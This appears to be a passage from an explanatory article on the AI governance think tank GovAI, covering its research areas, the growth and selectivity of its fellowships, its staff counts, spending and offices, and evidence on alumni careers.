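GovAI's research is now broader than the Policy Team's original plan. In its report on 2025, GovAI described six areas of work: risk management at AI companies, threat modelling, US policy, the economics of AI, regulatory design, and the governance of AI agents (systems that carry out tasks with little supervision). The research team grew from 11 to 17 people that year.

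Corporate governance has lasted best. Schuett, who now goes by Jonas Freund, leads the Risk Management Team and regularly advises AI companies and governments, according to GovAI's page *Jonas Freund*. In 2025 he, Anderljung and three colleagues identified problems with company policies that allow weaker safeguards when a competitor has released a similarly risky model. Much of the team's work for 2026 concerns how companies can comply with new laws, so it now overlaps with the regulation bet.

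Compute governance is no longer a separate research area at GovAI. This may be partly because Heim left in early 2024 to lead technical governance work at RAND, an American research institute. Other projects still cover the subject, such as a forecast of how many models will exceed the compute thresholds that some regulators use, and a comparison of data centre costs in the US and the United Arab Emirates.

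The 2022 plan did not prioritise economics or threat modelling. In 2023 GovAI hired Sam Manning as its first staff researcher on how automation affects work. Threat modelling means working out how AI could lead to a particular harm and estimating how likely that is. In 2025 Luca Righetti, who started the threat modelling team, considered a case in which AI enabled many more science graduates to make a virus as complex as influenza and plan an attack with it. He estimated that the yearly chance of an epidemic caused by a lone attacker might rise from 0.15% to 1%, adding about 12,000 expected deaths a year. Six specialists and five experienced forecasters reached similar middle estimates, all with high uncertainty. Such work estimates how large a risk is before anyone recommends a rule against it, a step the 2022 plan largely took for granted.

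For 2026, GovAI also planned to study how society can withstand harm from AI, how states use it, how it might increase economic growth, and what happens when AI automates AI research. Anderljung co-wrote a recent paper on measuring that automation.

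## Fellowships, hiring and the growth of the staff

The Policy Team started with three people, and GovAI needed more to broaden its research. Several of GovAI's long-term researchers first joined in temporary posts meant to prepare people for the field. The oldest of these posts is the GovAI Fellowship.

### A way into the field

GovAI launched the fellowship in 2019. It received over 250 applications and took five fellows that summer, according to its *Annual Report 2019*, and planned spring and summer groups for 2020.

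In a 2020 conversation with Garfinkel, Anderljung said GovAI awarded ten fellowships a year. He thought nobody had managed since 2016 to build institutions that gave people a clear way into the field, and that the fellowship was one example of how to do it. Junior researchers could find similar openings at the Center for Security and Emerging Technology in Washington, at DeepMind and at OpenAI, but he thought there were probably fewer than a dozen a year. He advised anyone unsure about the field to "do a bit of it", perhaps by writing a dissertation on a relevant topic. Garfinkel agreed that he would advise his younger self to "get really lucky"; he had entered the field when hardly anyone else was interested.

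The fellowship stayed small for some years. When Emma Bluemke took over research management around the start of 2022, she began with a group of four and, as GovAI put it, "very little structure". Under her, the programme added regular question-and-answer sessions, career advice and chances to do policy work. It had 12 fellows in 2022 and 24 in 2023, split between summer and winter rounds.

### Three months with a supervisor

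Fellows spend three months on a research project of their own choice. According to GovAI's *Summer Fellowship 2026, Research Track*, each fellow has a supervisor from GovAI's team or its wider network. Fellows explore the field for two weeks, then settle on a proposal with the supervisor's advice. They might produce a report, a journal article, an opinion piece or a blog post. They also attend seminars and meet other researchers and officials. For the summer of 2023, GovAI offered a stipend to cover travel, accommodation and living costs, and could sponsor visas.

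Each fellow works on a different question, so GovAI needs many supervisors with different expertise. In its report on 2023, GovAI said it expected to need more outside supervisors to expand the programme. It found them the next year, and attributed this partly to the quality of the fellows' work.

GovAI originally aimed the fellowship at people early in their careers or new to the field. By 2024, more applicants were mid-career or later in a neighbouring field. GovAI says in its annual reports that it has refined how it selects fellows, but not what it scores them on.

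GovAI has been more specific about a second version of the fellowship, the Applied Track, which it first offered in summer 2026. This track is for people with experience in areas such as communications, fundraising, events or operations, who complete a project other than traditional research. GovAI's *Summer Fellowship 2026, Applied Track* lists operations and communications staff, research and programme managers, and policy engagement professionals among the people the field most needed. By July 2026 GovAI was taking applications for a second round, to start in winter 2027.

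### How hard is it to get in?

GovAI's annual reports give both applications and places for four years:

| Year | Applications | Fellows | Share accepted |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2019 | over 250 | 5 | under 2% |
| 2023 | 670 | 24 | 3.6% |
| 2024 | 9,700 | 36 | 0.37% |
| 2025 | 18,000 | 81 | 0.45% |

On these figures the fellowship was easier to get into in 2023 than in 2019, and about ten times harder a year later.

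The 2019 and 2025 rates are not strictly comparable. In 2019 there was one summer group, so all the applications were for that year's places. In later years people often applied in one year to start in the next. For example, the deadline for GovAI's *UK Winter Fellowship 2027, Applied Track* was 12 July 2026. When a programme is growing quickly, dividing one year's fellows by that year's applications makes the odds look worse than they were. One person can also apply to several rounds.

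The applicants have probably changed too. In 2019 few people outside a small community had heard of AI governance, so most applicants had probably thought about it already. Applications rose more than fourteenfold between 2023 and 2024. GovAI's *Annual Report 2024* (2025) presents this as a sign of growing interest in the field, but wider advertising could also explain the increase. A strong candidate's chances may have fallen much less than the overall acceptance rate.

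Growth was not steady before that either. In the same report, Garfinkel wrote that applications had grown more than a hundredfold in three years. That implies GovAI received fewer than 100 applications in 2021, well under half the number for the first round, unless it counted them differently.

The number of fellows in 2025 is also slightly uncertain. Garfinkel gave 74 in his opening letter to the report on that year, while the section on training gives 81. GovAI said the total was up 125% from 36 in 2024, which fits only the higher figure. In 2025 it ran three rounds instead of two, with groups in London starting in January and July and its first American group in Washington in October. GovAI now says more than a hundred people take part each year.

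### Research Scholars and Research Fellows

Research Scholars hold one-year visiting posts, which give them more time than fellows to build expertise and contacts. Some go on secondment to a government department or an international body. The scholar programme has grown much more slowly than the fellowship. GovAI supported 14 scholars in 2024 and 15 in 2025, and planned for 18 to 20 in 2026.

Research Fellows, despite the similar name, are longer-term members of staff. A few people have held all three kinds of post. Lennart Heim arrived as a winter fellow with limited experience, became a Research Scholar and then joined the permanent research staff within about two years. GovAI called him "in many ways an advertisement" for its training.

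GovAI has also tried a part-time course for people who cannot leave their jobs. It piloted an eight-week version for American policy practitioners in 2023 and ran a twelve-week version in 2025. Sixteen people completed the second, and 90% of those who answered a survey said they would strongly recommend it. For autumn 2026, GovAI planned a version for think tank researchers and staff in Congress and the US executive branch.

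### Who did the hiring

Anderljung ran recruitment in the Oxford years. The fellowship began within about a year of his arrival in a job that included recruitment, so he very probably helped to set it up. The annual reports do not credit anyone with creating it, and the idea may have come from Dafoe, who directed the group, or Leung, who was also a project manager.

After GovAI left Oxford, other people took over much of this work. Bluemke built up the fellowship. GovAI hired Anna Ringvold after the start of 2023 to run its hiring rounds, and she made them more efficient and took work off other staff. Valerie Belu, a political scientist who had taught at Oxford, took over the fellowship in early 2024, when Bluemke left for Anthropic. She became Head of Talent Development in January 2025 and Director of Talent that June, with a team of four. By November 2026, GovAI listed three people with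 "hiring" in their job titles, two who ran its talent systems, a head of the Washington fellowship and five research managers.

When Anderljung became Director of Policy and Research in 2024, GovAI replaced the Policy Team with more flexible groups organised by subject. He probably had a large say in which researchers to hire, since he was managing their work. But others ran the fellowship as it grew from 12 people a year to more than 80.

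### From five researchers to sixty names

GovAI's staff figures count different groups of people:

| Date | Number | Who is included |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 2018 | 5 | full-time researchers |
| 2019 | 7 | core researchers |
| 2020 | 9 | core researchers |
| Start of 2024 | about 20 | full-time staff, permanent and visiting |
| May 2024 | 25 | everyone on the staff list |
| End of 2024 | 30 | full-time staff, permanent and visiting |
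| End of 2025 | 40 | full-time staff, permanent and visiting |
| November 2026 | 60 | everyone on the team page, without affiliates or the board |

The first three numbers, from GovAI's *Annual Report 2018* and its successors, leave out managers such as Anderljung, as well as the FHI and university staff who handled the group's administration. After its 2021 relaunch, GovAI had to build up its own support staff.

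GovAI's total staff has grown faster than its number of researchers. The May 2024 staff list has 16 researchers and 9 others, not counting Garfinkel as a researcher. Counted the same way, the November 2026 page has 27 researchers and 33 others, so managers and support staff now outnumber researchers. GovAI needed some of these additional staff after it became independent, to take over work that its former sponsor, Effective Ventures, used to do. Some support the fellowships, whose participants are not on the staff list.

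In 2020 Anderljung hoped for a "dozen great researchers in Oxford". In May 2024, when its office was still there, GovAI had 16 researchers, but nine were Research Scholars on one-year posts and three had their main jobs elsewhere. The other four, including Anderljung, were long-term researchers on the staff. By November 2026 GovAI had left Oxford and had 27 researchers, of whom 16 were scholars, one was a visiting fellow and ten were in longer-term posts.

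Relying on scholars helps GovAI take up new subjects as AI changes, but it also means much of the research staff may leave each year, which makes it harder to build the narrower expertise Anderljung wanted.

Affiliates, who have jobs elsewhere, now make up a much smaller share of GovAI. The *Annual Report 2020* lists nine core researchers and 21 affiliates and collaborators. GovAI now has 60 people on its team and 26 affiliates. It has become a more conventional think tank rather than the loose network Anderljung expected in 2021.

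### Money and new offices

GovAI spent $3.9 million in 2023, $6.07 million in 2024 and $11.9 million in 2025. Staff costs, which include the fellows, were about 60% of the total in both 2024 and 2025, so they roughly doubled to about $7 million. Spending on offices and equipment rose from about $600,000 to about $2.4 million, partly because of the one-off cost of fitting out a new office in London.

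Open Philanthropy was still GovAI's largest funder in early 2024, when GovAI expected a new Open Philanthropy commitment to cover most of its costs for two years. Good Ventures lists a $3 million general support grant made after the December 2021 one, but that is too small to be the whole commitment. Other donors have included Longview Philanthropy, the Waking Up Foundation and the Survival and Flourishing Fund.

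GovAI wanted to depend less on a few donors and planned to hire a full-time fundraiser in 2024, then again in 2025. Nobody on the November 2026 team page has that title.

In April 2025 GovAI moved its British office from Oxford to King's Cross in London. It expected some disruption for staff, but wanted a larger pool of candidates, more space for fellows and visitors, and easier contact with policymakers. That November the UK's AI minister spoke at an event there, as did Leung, who had been a project manager alongside Anderljung and was by then the prime minister's AI adviser.

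GovAI took longer to establish itself in Washington. In its report on 2023, it said it hoped to hire one or two policy researchers there, but it spent comparatively little time on American policymakers in 2024. It held its first Washington fellowship in October 2025 and opened an office in the city in 2026. It also has some staff in San Francisco.

### Did the fellowship make these careers?

GovAI's former fellows and scholars have worked at the UK AI Security Institute, the EU AI Office, the US Senate and the US Department of Commerce. Others have gone to OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, or to think tanks such as RAND. One Research Scholar from the first group later led a team at the British think tank Demos, and another founded an organisation that arranges talks between American and Chinese researchers.

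These lists show that employers GovAI cares about hire its alumni, but not how many alumni went elsewhere or what the same people would have done without GovAI. GovAI selects its fellows from thousands of applicants, and many of them would probably have found good jobs anyway. The number of jobs in AI governance also grew quickly from 2023.

About 60% of alumni have a longer-term job in AI governance a year after their fellowship. Most of the rest are in graduate education, temporary posts or other fields (GovAI counts AI safety as another field). These figures are more useful than a count that leaves out the people who did something else, but they still have no comparison group.

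In 2024 GovAI surveyed alumni of the fellowship. The average respondent thought it had sped up their career by a year and increased their impact by 50%. The survey was right to ask what difference the programme had made, but people are bad at guessing how their lives would have gone otherwise, and those who enjoyed a programme may be more likely to answer its survey. GovAI did not report how many had replied.

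The best available test would be to compare fellows with applicants who narrowly missed a place. GovAI has so many applicants that it should have plenty of people to compare. It has built a database of its alumni's careers, and would also need career data on the applicants who missed out.

The evidence is better for GovAI's own staff. At least four of the ten longer-term researchers on its November 2026 page had been Research Scholars: Alan Chan, Sophie Williams, Matthew van der Merwe and John Halstead. GovAI could watch them work for a year before offering them a longer post. Halstead, now Director of Research, already had a doctorate and had worked at two other organisations close to effective altruism, so his year as a Scholar was probably more a trial period than training.
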